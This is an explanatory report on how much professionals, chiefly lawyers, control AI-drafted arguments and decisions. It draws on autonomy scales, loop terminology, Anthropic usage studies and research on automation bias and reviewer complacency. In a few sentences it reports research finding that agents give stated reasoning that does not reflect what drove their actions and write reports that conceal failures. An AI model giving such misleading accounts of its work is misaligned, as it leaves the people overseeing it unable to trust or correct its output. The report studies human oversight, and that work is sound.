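# Human control over AI-generated arguments and decisions in professional work

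## What does it mean to control an argument or a decision that a machine produced?

Human control over machine-produced work is the extent to which a person's own choices and reasons determine the content of an argument or the outcome of a decision. This has become a practical concern in several professions. A lawyer signs a brief that software drafted, a judge rules on bail with a risk score available, an insurer's reviewer confirms a denial that a program proposed, and a consultant presents an analysis that nobody on the team wrote. A named person is responsible for each of these results, but how much that person decided varies widely and cannot be inferred from their signature.

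### The systems

Most of this software uses machine learning. The developer supplies examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the program's outputs fit them. In a tax calculator, by contrast, a programmer writes the rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines machine learning as a field in which models learn from data rather than being explicitly programmed. A system trained on the records of many past defendants, including whether each later missed a court date, can assign a score to a new defendant.

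A language model is a machine-learning system that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then refine it, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer and partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. Singapore's Ministry of Law, in its *Guide for Using Generative AI in the Legal Sector* (2026), points out two properties that matter to professional users: the same input often yields different outputs, and errors can sit among true statements in prose that reads as coherent and persuasive. False content that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination, and the standard example in law is a court case that does not exist.

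An agent is a language model with tools that let it search, edit files or send messages over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which waits after each reply, an agent can open a case file, run searches, read the results, revise its plan and write a document before anyone looks. Bengio and colleagues include "little to no human oversight" in their definition of an agent, as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead treat autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can be designed to ask permission before every action, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple task. This definition suits professional work better because it leaves open how much the person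 does.

### A score and an argument

A score is a number used to recommend a decision. For example, a score of seven out of ten for risk of reoffending points towards detention. A generated argument is a text that gives reasons for a conclusion.

A score comes without reasons, so a judge who uses one still has to find reasons to justify a ruling. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use such a judge, who weighs the score alongside legal reasoning and impressions of the case, as their example of a person whose thinking stays separate from the machine's. A generated argument, by contrast, includes reasons, and the reader can adopt them wholesale without forming any of their own. Those reasons may also not be the ones that produced the conclusion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list among the hazards of agents stated reasoning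 that does not reflect what drove their actions.

The amount of material to check also differs. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the overseer of an older predictive system had a single output to judge. Long text often has no single correct answer to compare it with, and an agent adds intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them. Scores are still hard to oversee, because nobody can verify a risk score of seven by looking at one defendant, and a scoring system's errors show up over many cases. A minute's search can expose an invented precedent, but it is harder to check the rest of an argument, including whether its reasons hold and whether it leaves out a better one.

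### From automated to interactive use

In automated use, a system completes a task with little or no human input after the initial instruction. In interactive use, the person and the system exchange questions, drafts and corrections before reaching a result. These are the ends of a scale, and most work falls between them. Engineers have defined levels between these ends for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely.

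Feng and colleagues grade control by the role left to the user. They illustrate all five of their levels with the same request, from a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- As an operator, the user plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand.
- As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, keeps the data analysis, hands over the reading, and can take over the agent's share at any moment.
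- As a consultant, the user comments on drafts and asks for changes. The agent leads, and the user can pause it but cannot take the work over.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for instance on a login or on the format of the report.
- As an observer, the user receives a finished report and has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

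The model, the tools and the request stay the same, so the differences come from design alone. There is a similar difference in ordinary use. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange in the company's chat and Cowork products, but a single prompt in its coding agent.

A scale of this kind measures how much a person participates, which is only loosely related to how much the person decides. For example, someone can exchange thirty messages with a chatbot and accept every suggestion it makes.

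### In, on and over the loop

Another set of terms describes a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output and acts on it. A person in the loop approves each output, a person on the loop watches and steps in when needed, and a person over the loop sets the aims and reviews overall results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a typical failure of each: people in the loop rubber-stamp outputs when the volume is high, people on the loop become less watchful over time, and people over the loop find harm to individuals late.

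Baum and Laux think the spatial terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" hide a causal difference. They call the person in the loop a gate, because the process yields no output without that person's contribution. The person on the loop is a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can stop or redirect it. If the person falls asleep, a process with a gate releases nothing, while one with only a switch keeps releasing output. An older scale of automation obscures this difference by putting "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the human has limited time to veto" on neighbouring rungs, as if one were just slightly more automated than the other.

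A person whose sign-off is required is in the loop even if they give it mechanically, so a person can be in the loop without overseeing anything. Human oversight means monitoring a system's output with the power to correct, reject or stop it. A reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading has that power but does no monitoring. Baum and Laux go further and assign oversight to someone outside the process, whose contribution it does not need in order to run. This is difficult in professional work, where the lawyer who drafts with the system is often the only person who checks the output. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to fill both roles, and they suggest adding a second, independent reviewer at a higher level or software that reveals disagreements. For a professional working alone, the useful distinction is between responding by reflex and conscious oversight, in which the person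 attends to the particular output, understands it and makes a decision about it.

The labels also vary in meaning from paper to paper. Bengio and colleagues use "human in the loop" for people who review and approve actions before a system executes them. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the phrase only for systems in which AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively, and uses "AI in the loop" for systems in which the person decides and the machine advises. A vendor's promise of a human in the loop therefore means little until one knows which actions need whose approval. The degree of human control can also change from step to step within one system. In an example from Baum and Laux, a driver must confirm every lane change, can override the route, and can influence emergency braking only by adjusting its sensitivity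 beforehand.

### Six parts of control

Control over an argument consists of six choices: which question to answer, which facts to use, which sources to rely on, which line of argument to take, how to word it, and whether to act on the result. The same choices apply to decisions. When an insurer refuses to cover a treatment, for example, the sources may be clinical guidelines, and the wording is the text of the letter to the patient.

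Suppose a law firm represents several hundred former tenants who want their deposits back from one large landlord. In one case, the landlord files a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end the suit at the outset, arguing that the tenant has no valid claim even if the facts alleged are true. The landlord says the tenant sued too late and never sent the written demand that the lease requires. The tenant did send an email, and the landlord replied, disputing the amount. The tenant's lawyer now has to answer the motion with a brief.

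(a) She works paragraph by paragraph with a chatbot. She thinks the point about lateness is weak and decides to spend most of the brief on the demand. She types in the facts, including the landlord's reply. The chatbot suggests arguing either that an email counts as a written demand or that the landlord gave up the requirement by answering the email on its merits. She prefers the second argument and asks for cases. The chatbot gives her five. She looks them all up in a legal database, drops two, rewrites a paragraph that overstates one of the others, and files the brief.

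(b) She uploads the case file to an agent and tells it only to draft an answer to the motion. Within the hour, the agent finishes a brief. Most of its pages are about lateness. It also includes a short argument that an email is a written demand, cites nine cases and leaves out the landlord's reply. She reads it through, finds it sound and files it.

(c) The firm has so many of these cases that it builds a pipeline. Software collects new motions from the court's electronic records, picks out those that match a familiar pattern, has an AI agent draft responses, and files them under the lawyer's name without anyone reading them. The lawyer approved the rules for what counts as routine, and once a quarter she checks how many motions the firm has defeated.

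| Part of control | (a) Chatbot, paragraph by paragraph | (b) Agent, one instruction | (c) Pipeline, filed unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Lawyer | Agent, within the instruction | Pipeline, within rules the lawyer approved |
| Facts | Lawyer | Agent, from the file | Pipeline |
| Sources | Chatbot proposed, lawyer chose | Agent | Pipeline |
| Line of argument | Chatbot proposed, lawyer chose | Agent | Pipeline |
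| Wording | Both | Agent | Pipeline |
| Whether to act | Lawyer | Lawyer | Pipeline, under the same rules |

The middle column describes what happened that afternoon and would have been different if the lawyer had stepped in. Reading the brief gave her power over all six parts, but she used it on only one. If she had noticed the missing reply and sent the draft back, she would have settled the line of argument as well. In Baum and Laux's terms, a person who intervenes becomes causally necessary to that particular output. But the reply was not in the brief, so she could not find it by reading the brief. Baum and Laux also test whether someone's judgment is separate from the machine's by asking whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgment by independent means. The lawyer could have done so with the file and a library to hand. However, if she knows the case only through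 the brief, her picture of it depends on the agent's selection, and her approval is a weak check on that selection. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information shows it is wrong, weakens that check further.

The left-hand column presents a favorable case of interactive use. If the lawyer had accepted the machine's first suggestion each time, the result would have been close to (b). The six parts also do not count equally. A lawyer who chooses the question and the line of argument but lets the machine write the sentences controls more of the brief than one who polishes every sentence of an argument she did not choose.

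Senior partners have long signed what junior associates wrote, so (b) has a precedent. The two cases are alike by the table's criteria, because the partner also settles little beyond whether to file. But an associate can explain which arguments were left out and why, and has a career at stake in the answer. An agent will also give an explanation on request, but Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents' reports can conceal failures.

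The loop terms apply to individual steps. The lawyer is in the loop for filing in (a) and (b), since nothing reaches the court without her. In (b), however, the agent chooses cases without needing her approval, whether or not she is watching. In (c) she is over the loop. Baum and Laux would classify her advance rules and quarterly review as forms of being on the loop, but they also conclude that neither can change an individual decision before it takes effect. The firm's quarterly figures therefore don't help a tenant whose best argument was left out.

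### Control and responsibility

The lawyer is responsible for all three briefs. Singapore's Ministry of Law states this principle, and the country's Legal Profession Act 1966 makes lawyers responsible for their work product and requires them to have the knowledge, skill and experience to advise competently. Responsibility here means having to answer for the result, and a rule assigns it before drafting starts. Control depends on how a particular brief came to say what it says. It comes in degrees, and other people can have some of it. For example, an engineer who wrote the pipeline's drafting template has shaped hundreds of briefs without signing any of them.

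Darapaneni and colleagues try to bring the two closer by splitting a machine-assisted decision into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and asking who answers for what at each stage. At the decision stage, they ask whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised judgment or acted by reflex. If the person acted by reflex, they argue, whoever answers for the recommendation also answers for the decision. Where an AI agent carries out every stage after the prediction, the organisation that delegated the task answers for all of it. They offer this as their own synthesis, and a court need not follow it. Philosophers have asked more generally what link between a person and a system would make it fair to hold the person to account.

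Software suppliers have a narrower responsibility. The Ministry of Law expects them to provide security features, privacy protections and basic integrity, and leaves users to judge which tool is suitable. In (c), choosing the tool was one of the few decisions the lawyer made. If the court throws out the tenant's case because the brief ignored the landlord's reply, the lawyer cannot defend the argument as her own, because she never saw it. But she can fairly be asked to defend her earlier decision to treat such motions as routine and let the answers go out unread.

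## How much do professionals decide when AI works alone, and when they work with it step by step?

Much of the evidence on how people divide work with AI comes from the companies that sell it, because they have the usage logs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published usage studies with data going back to January 2025. The studies are very large, but software and education dominate the data. Researchers interested in legal briefs or medical diagnoses therefore have to extrapolate from other kinds of work, and from measures that Anthropic designed for a different purpose, to study AI's effect on the economy.

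### Automated and collaborative conversations

Anthropic uses a model to sort each conversation into one of five types. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user sends the result back for changes, such as asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Anthropic counts both types as automation. It counts the other three as augmentation, its word for collaborative use. In these, the user works on a task with Claude over several passes, gets feedback on their own work, or asks for an explanation.

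In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) tracked the shares of collaborative and automated use over a year of chat conversations. Collaborative use led by 56% to 41% in January 2025. By August, automated use had overtaken it as directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% of the total. In November, collaborative use was ahead again, by 52% to 45%. Anthropic suggested that new features such as file creation and persistent memory may have encouraged people to stay involved, but it still thought the underlying trend was towards automation.

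Companies use the programming interface to build Claude into their own software, where a program can send Claude a request with no person present. Automated use dominated that traffic in November 2025. In the March 2026 edition, which used data from February, Anthropic reported a slight rise in collaborative chat and a sharp fall in automation through the interface, though requests there were still far more likely to be directive than in chat. The fall is hard to interpret because a change in the mix of requests could move the figure without any person taking back a decision. Coding work had been moving from chat to the interface as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew, and Claude Code splits one job into many small requests that Anthropic labels as separate tasks.

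The 52% doesn't show that most use involves close human oversight, although PYMNTS's trade press article *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* treated it as a sign of that. None of the five types records whether anyone checked the AI's output. A student who asks for an explanation of inflation counts as collaborative, even though there is no piece of work to oversee. The person who asked for a more casual version of the email presumably read the first version and disliked it, but her use counts as automated.

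### How much a task leaves open

The June 2026 edition has a second measure that comes closer to measuring control. A model rates how much Claude decides on its own in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). The two measures can give opposite results. Anthropic uses "Translate this document" as an example of a directive request, yet translations receive some of the lowest autonomy ratings because the source text largely determines the answer, and so do calculations. Websites, games and presentations rate high because making them requires choosing among many options.

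A legal brief is probably more like the website than the translation. The law and the facts limit what it can contain, but two competent lawyers given the same file would write different briefs. A lawyer who has AI write the whole brief therefore gives up more decisions than someone who has it translate a document, even if their instructions are equally short.

Anthropic used the scale to compare its chat and Cowork products with Claude Code. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, by an average of 0.37 points across all kinds. About a third of this gap came from people producing different things in Claude Code, and the rest came from people delegating more of the work on the same kinds of output. Blog posts are the clearest example, with 13 rounds of exchange compared with a single prompt in Claude Code.

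Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of the others, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. Among conversations that all ran on Sonnet, a less powerful class, a gap of 0.26 points remained. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. The users also differ, and someone who opens a coding agent to write a blog post may have wanted to delegate from the start. A few tenths of a point is a modest difference on a five-point scale, and an average rating doesn't show which decisions account for it.

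### Who decides what, and who decides how

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them as planning (the goal, the approach and the standard for calling the work finished) or execution (matters such as which files to edit and what code to write). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

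This division makes sense for software, because a client rarely cares which file a programmer changed. It works less well for legal argument, where choosing between two precedents, or between "must" and "may", looks like execution but can lose the case. The method also depends on decisions leaving a trace in the transcript. When an agent passes over a document without comment, as with the landlord's reply in the motion to dismiss, a model reading the transcript may find no decision to list.

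The same study found that people can delegate more without understanding less. The researchers had a model rate each user's expertise at the task, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. In one example, an accountant who has never used Python tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and catches the unusual case that the script mishandles at the month-end close. The accountant counts as an expert at this task and, by any reasonable standard, controls the result without having written any of the code.

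In typical expert sessions, each prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Sessions rated intermediate or higher reached what Anthropic calls verified success 28 to 33% of the time, against 15% for novice sessions. Verified success means that the transcript contains hard evidence, such as a passed test. A model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may make its user look more expert. Even so, the accountant's case shows that one precise instruction can decide more of the outcome than a dozen vague replies.

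This kind of control depends on knowledge that the person already has, which heavy delegation may erode. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their usage data and found that those who automated more of their sessions reported learning from AI at about the same rate as everyone else. The respondents were judging their own learning, and Anthropic accepts that the data do not rule out a loss of skill.

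### The five roles, applied to a brief

Feng and colleagues describe five roles, from operator to observer, based on what a design permits, while Anthropic's figures show what people did. For a legal brief, the roles leave a lawyer with roughly the following.

| Role | What the lawyer still decides |
|---|---|
| Operator | The question, the argument and the wording; the agent influences facts and sources through its searches and summaries |
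| Collaborator | The plan and whichever parts she keeps, with the option of taking back the rest |
| Consultant | Whatever she objects to in a draft; the agent settles what she doesn't notice |
| Approver | The answers to the agent's questions, and whether to sign off |
| Observer | The first instruction, whether to stop the agent, and what to do with the finished brief |

Professionals probably lose the most control when they go from collaborator to consultant. A collaborator has done some of the work on the file and can compare the agent's part with her own, whereas a consultant may know the case only through the drafts she comments on.

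These roles are hard to identify from logs. Thirteen exchanges could come from a collaborator who writes half the text or from a consultant who keeps asking for a warmer tone. The accountant, who gave a single instruction, would look like an observer, even though that instruction could contain every rule that matters.

### Approving more and interrupting more

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much freedom people give Claude Code in practice. By default the agent asks for approval before each action, which makes the user a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. Users can turn off these requests and let the agent run, and they can still interrupt it.

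According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 or more did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work that follows one prompt.

Oversight may weaken as people grow comfortable. Automatic approval removes a check before every action, and at an interruption rate of 9%, 91 turns in 100 run without interruption. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* took this view of the interruptions, observing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The rise in interruptions may also not reflect greater vigilance, since experienced users may set harder tasks, on which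 the agent goes wrong more often.

The other reading is that oversight changes form. A person who must approve dozens of small actions may soon click without looking, and removing the approval step then loses little oversight. People normally interrupt because they have noticed something, so the near doubling of the interruption rate suggests that they have moved from approving each step ("in the loop") to watching for trouble ("on the loop").

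The study reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a steady accumulation of trust. It adds that part of the rise may come from users adjusting the default setting to give Claude the independence they prefer once they know what it can do. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing whether people interrupt the turns that are going wrong, which an interruption rate can't show.

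Even on the more favorable reading, the habit may not transfer well to law. A programmer watching an agent gets signals while it works, such as a failed test or an error message. An agent writing a brief gives no such signal when it picks the weaker of two arguments, and the brief looks just as finished. Watching also gets harder as the agent works for longer. The median turn in Claude Code took about 45 seconds, which a person can sit through, but the very longest stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long in case they need to step in.

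In chat, experience is associated with the opposite behaviour. Anthropic found in the February data that people who had signed up at least six months earlier worked through tasks in several passes more often than newer users, and gave directive requests less often. Their conversations were also more likely to succeed, by about four percentage points after allowing for task, model and country. Both comparisons are between people who kept using Claude and people who had recently joined, and neither includes those who tried it, disliked it and left. Still, the findings make it unlikely that experience simply teaches people to give up control, and it is more plausible that they learn what each product is good for.

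### More text than anyone can read

Anthropic is the clearest example of how little a person can read of what several agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company was producing more code per person and processing more contracts, and human attention had become the limiting factor. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

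Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, explains how the company calculated this estimate. It assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the word or piece of a word that language models process. On these assumptions, a person in marketing and communications would need 12 hours to read a week of agent output. A person in legal, policy and trust would need 26 hours, and one in finance and accounting would need 43, which is more than a 40-hour working week. In engineering and research, the reading would take 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

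The legal figure implies about 390,000 words per person per week, the length of several novels. Employees are evidently not keeping up, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input. The share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) gives the same 22% as a share of employees' time, which is a larger claim.

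A lawyer in private practice might run four agents, each producing two draft briefs a day. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and Anthropic found an average of 2,400 words of output in each, or roughly 9,600 words a session. This example assumes that drafting a brief generates as much text, that the finished brief is 5,000 words long and cites nine cases, and that opening a case and comparing it with the brief takes ten minutes. If the lawyer reads 250 words a minute, the reading and checking times are as follows.

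| What the lawyer does | One brief | Eight briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the finished brief | 20 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Reads everything the agent wrote | 38 minutes | 5 hours 7 minutes |
| Reads the finished brief and checks its nine cases | 1 hour 50 minutes | 14 hours 40 minutes |

If the lawyer reads each brief and checks its cases, she can finish four in an eight-hour day, with no time for clients or court. But she can't know what the agents left out unless she also reads the case files. Reading a 30,000-word file adds two hours per brief, so she can finish only two a day, and she needs only one of her four agents for that.

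Several of these numbers are guesses, and a lawyer who knows the area will check a familiar precedent in seconds. She also doesn't need to read everything the agent writes. Partners never read all of an associate's notes, and much of an agent's working text is of no interest to anyone. But it is hard to know which parts matter. If the agent considered a document and set it aside, the only sign may be a line that she skips.

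A chatbot that waits after each reply can't produce much more text than its user has had a chance to read. She may skim, but she decides when the next reply comes. With agents, the amount of unread text depends on how many she starts, or how many her firm expects her to run.

Anthropic is an extreme case, and it has an interest in what its staff study shows. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, since it came out when a stock-market listing was possible within weeks. These doubts apply more to the productivity gains than to the reading time, because a company that sells agents benefits little from announcing that its staff can't read what the agents write.

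There is some sign of similar pressure elsewhere. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. If output grows while hiring slows, each employee has more to review. In a reorganised workplace, a manager may already have decided how much review a document gets by the time a professional opens it.

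### What the logs leave out

All of the usage figures describe what happened inside Anthropic's products, but professionals do much of their deciding elsewhere, so the figures can understate or overstate their control. A lawyer might get a draft from a single prompt, then spend the afternoon restructuring it in a word processor with the case file open. This counts as automated use in the logs. Another lawyer might go through 13 rounds of changes to tone and length, then file the result without looking up a single case. This would probably count as collaboration under Anthropic's categories.

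Anthropic acknowledges that its coding study can't observe whether people use or discard what a session produces. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. That is a serious gap here, because the study would exclude the legal pipeline that files documents unread. The classifications also rely on a model's reading of a transcript. Anthropic checks them against other records, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as changing code did show code changes, but there is no equally simple record of who chose an argument.

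The users are also an unusual group. About 30% of survey respondents in the June index worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment. Legal occupations were among the fastest-growing groups outside software in the coding study, but a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts is not typical of the profession.

### Whether conversation keeps the person in control

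Working with AI step by step gives people more chances to decide, and those doing more valuable work seem to take at least some of them. In the June index, Anthropic found that conversations about the tasks of higher-paid occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those about the tasks of lower-paid ones. Claude also wrote 1.34 times as much per turn in these conversations, so its greater output didn't come with less involvement by the person.

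Even when a user works with AI step by step, the first draft comes with an opening argument, an order of points and a set of cases, and most of what she then types responds to these. She can improve every paragraph of a brief about lateness without asking whether lateness was the right point to argue. This is less likely when she states her own plan before asking for text, as the lawyer with the chatbot did in her answer to the motion to dismiss.

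Conversation can also change what the user thinks. Researchers have found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, and professionals often ask for similar persuasion. A lawyer who types "which of these two points is stronger, and why?" is asking for an argument for one side, and she will get a fluent one. She might be harder to persuade than someone discussing politics, because she answers to a client and faces an opponent ready to exploit her mistakes. But she may also have no view of her own to weigh against the answer.

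A professional can be persuaded by AI and still be in control. Lawyers change their minds after talking to colleagues, and often write better briefs as a result. If a chatbot points out to a lawyer that the landlord responded to the substance of the tenant's email, and she reads the email and agrees, the reason has become her own and she could defend it in court. But if she agrees because the chatbot's paragraph reads well, the argument is still the chatbot's, however long they discussed it. The transcript may look the same in both cases, because it doesn't record whether she opened the email.

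## Why is checking a machine's work harder than it looks?

Reviewing AI's work is hard because the reviewer has to look for mistakes without knowing whether there are any, in text that already reads well. It looks easy because reading a brief takes much less time than writing one. Researchers studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits long before language models existed. They found that people both accept wrong output and reject correct output, and that trying to reduce one error can increase the other.

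### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to a machine, persists with newer AI tools. Bengio and colleagues report that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check an AI's work. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Workers who had expressed favourable views of AI in an earlier survey missed more of the wrong figures. Sceptical workers rejected more of the correct ones but were more accurate overall.

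Half of the workers had to enter a correction whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and they marked fewer figures as wrong than the other workers did. They seem to have been avoiding effort, which is how Beck and colleagues interpret the result. Their accuracy did not fall, however, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Having to supply a correction seems to discourage both careless and justified objections.

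To learn which systems deserve their trust, people need to find out when they were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded participants 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Beck and colleagues likewise found that three wrong figures at the start did not make workers more careful with the next seven.

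The questions in the chatbot experiment were hard. A similar group of students had answered only 47% of them correctly with two options to choose from, so participants had little knowledge to help them resist the chatbot. A lawyer knows more about her field but gets slower feedback. The ruling may come months after the brief, and it may not mention the argument the chatbot talked her out of.

Reviewers may also doubt an output without acting on that doubt. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts assessing teaching videos agreed much less with AI assessments that contained planted errors than with correct ones. But they revised their own ratings at similarly low rates, 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

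### Staying close to the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. An anchored reviewer forms a judgment instead of simply following the machine, but she starts from the machine's answer. A consultant checking a forecast of 12% growth might work on it all afternoon and settle on 11%, when she would have reached 6% without seeing the forecast. The revised figure feels like her own, so she has no reason to suspect that the draft influenced it. In a brief, the anchor may be the draft's choice of lead argument.

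Researchers can detect the influence of advice by asking people for their own judgment before showing them the machine's. Pathologists tested this way in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave up a correct assessment after wrong AI advice in about 7% of cases. In ordinary work, nobody records what the reviewer would have thought without the machine's draft.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

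People become complacent when a system has worked well for so long that they stop looking closely. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 CVs each to review. Some had an AI that was right about 99% of the time, others had one right about 85% or 75% of the time, and a control group had none. Recruiters with the weaker AI were less likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically. Accepting advice that is right 99% of the time is mostly sensible, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove complacency. The harm comes when a recruiter has stopped reading the CVs and accepts the 1% of advice that is wrong.

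Attention also fails in people who are trying to concentrate. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which very little happens. Inspectors also miss rare targets disproportionately often, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that AI output can therefore become harder to verify as it becomes more accurate.

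Rare errors also weaken the incentive to check. Suppose a firm pays reviewers for correct results and the AI is right 99 times in 100. A reviewer who approves everything unread earns almost the full amount. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes earlier work by Bastani and Cachon on this problem, and Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Under the simplest schemes, which pay a fixed sum per correct result, the minimum payment is inversely proportional to the error rate, so reducing errors from 5% to 1% multiplies it by five.

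The proof assumes reviewers who care only about money and effort. A lawyer also cares about her clients and her licence, but fear of discipline weakens in the same way if errors are rare and few are discovered. Yin and colleagues avoid this result with a bonus for catching errors that the firm has planted.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct machine advice, a fault researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares participants from the United States Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation.

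A reviewer can put in less effort because of a machine's advice and still fail to follow that advice when they should. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants saw a statement and an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. When the AI was confident, participants would have been more accurate if they had simply followed it. They gave the AI roughly the weight it deserved, but they overrated their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, although this made their own judgments only slightly worse.

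These results seem to conflict with those of Jones and colleagues, whose participants often gave in to a chatbot that was wrong. The form of the advice may explain part of the difference. Participants in the fact-checking experiment saw a number, whereas a chatbot produces arguments. Jones and colleagues found conversation substantially more persuasive than simply stating the answer. If the form of the advice does matter, lawyers who discuss a case with a chatbot have more reason to worry about automation bias than judges who receive a risk score.

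### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, but her argument applies to most kinds of automated work. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. The operator also has to monitor the automated tasks and take over when something goes wrong.

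Taking over from an automatic system demands more skill than routine operation, because operators usually step in when something out of the ordinary has happened. But skill fades without practice, and the system now does the work that kept operators in practice. Their knowledge fades too, because people retain what they use and understand it by seeing the effects of their own decisions. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

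Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who steps in during an emergency has no such preparation. The lawyer who uploaded a case file to an agent and received a finished brief is similarly unprepared. She has not spent hours working through the file, which might have led her to notice the landlord's reply.

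A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asks a person to check those decisions. When the two disagree, it is unclear which to believe. Bainbridge concluded that the person checking "has been given an impossible task" and could at most judge whether the computer's decisions seemed broadly acceptable.

A lawyer who doubts a draft can usually take a day to study the file and check the argument by reading the cases, whereas a power station operator can't recalculate a control system's decisions in real time. The loss of practice is harder to avoid. If junior lawyers no longer do the research and drafting that taught their seniors to recognise a bad argument, firms will have to teach that skill another way. Bainbridge expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in training, because they give people the fewest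 chances to learn on the job.

### Errors on the page and errors of omission

An error of commission is a mistake present in the output, such as an invented case, a misquotation or a wrong account of what a court decided. An error of omission is something missing from the output, such as a controlling precedent. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that finding these two kinds of error takes different kinds of work. A reviewer can find a misquotation by comparing it with the original judgment. But nothing in the output points to an omission, so the only way to find one is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do.

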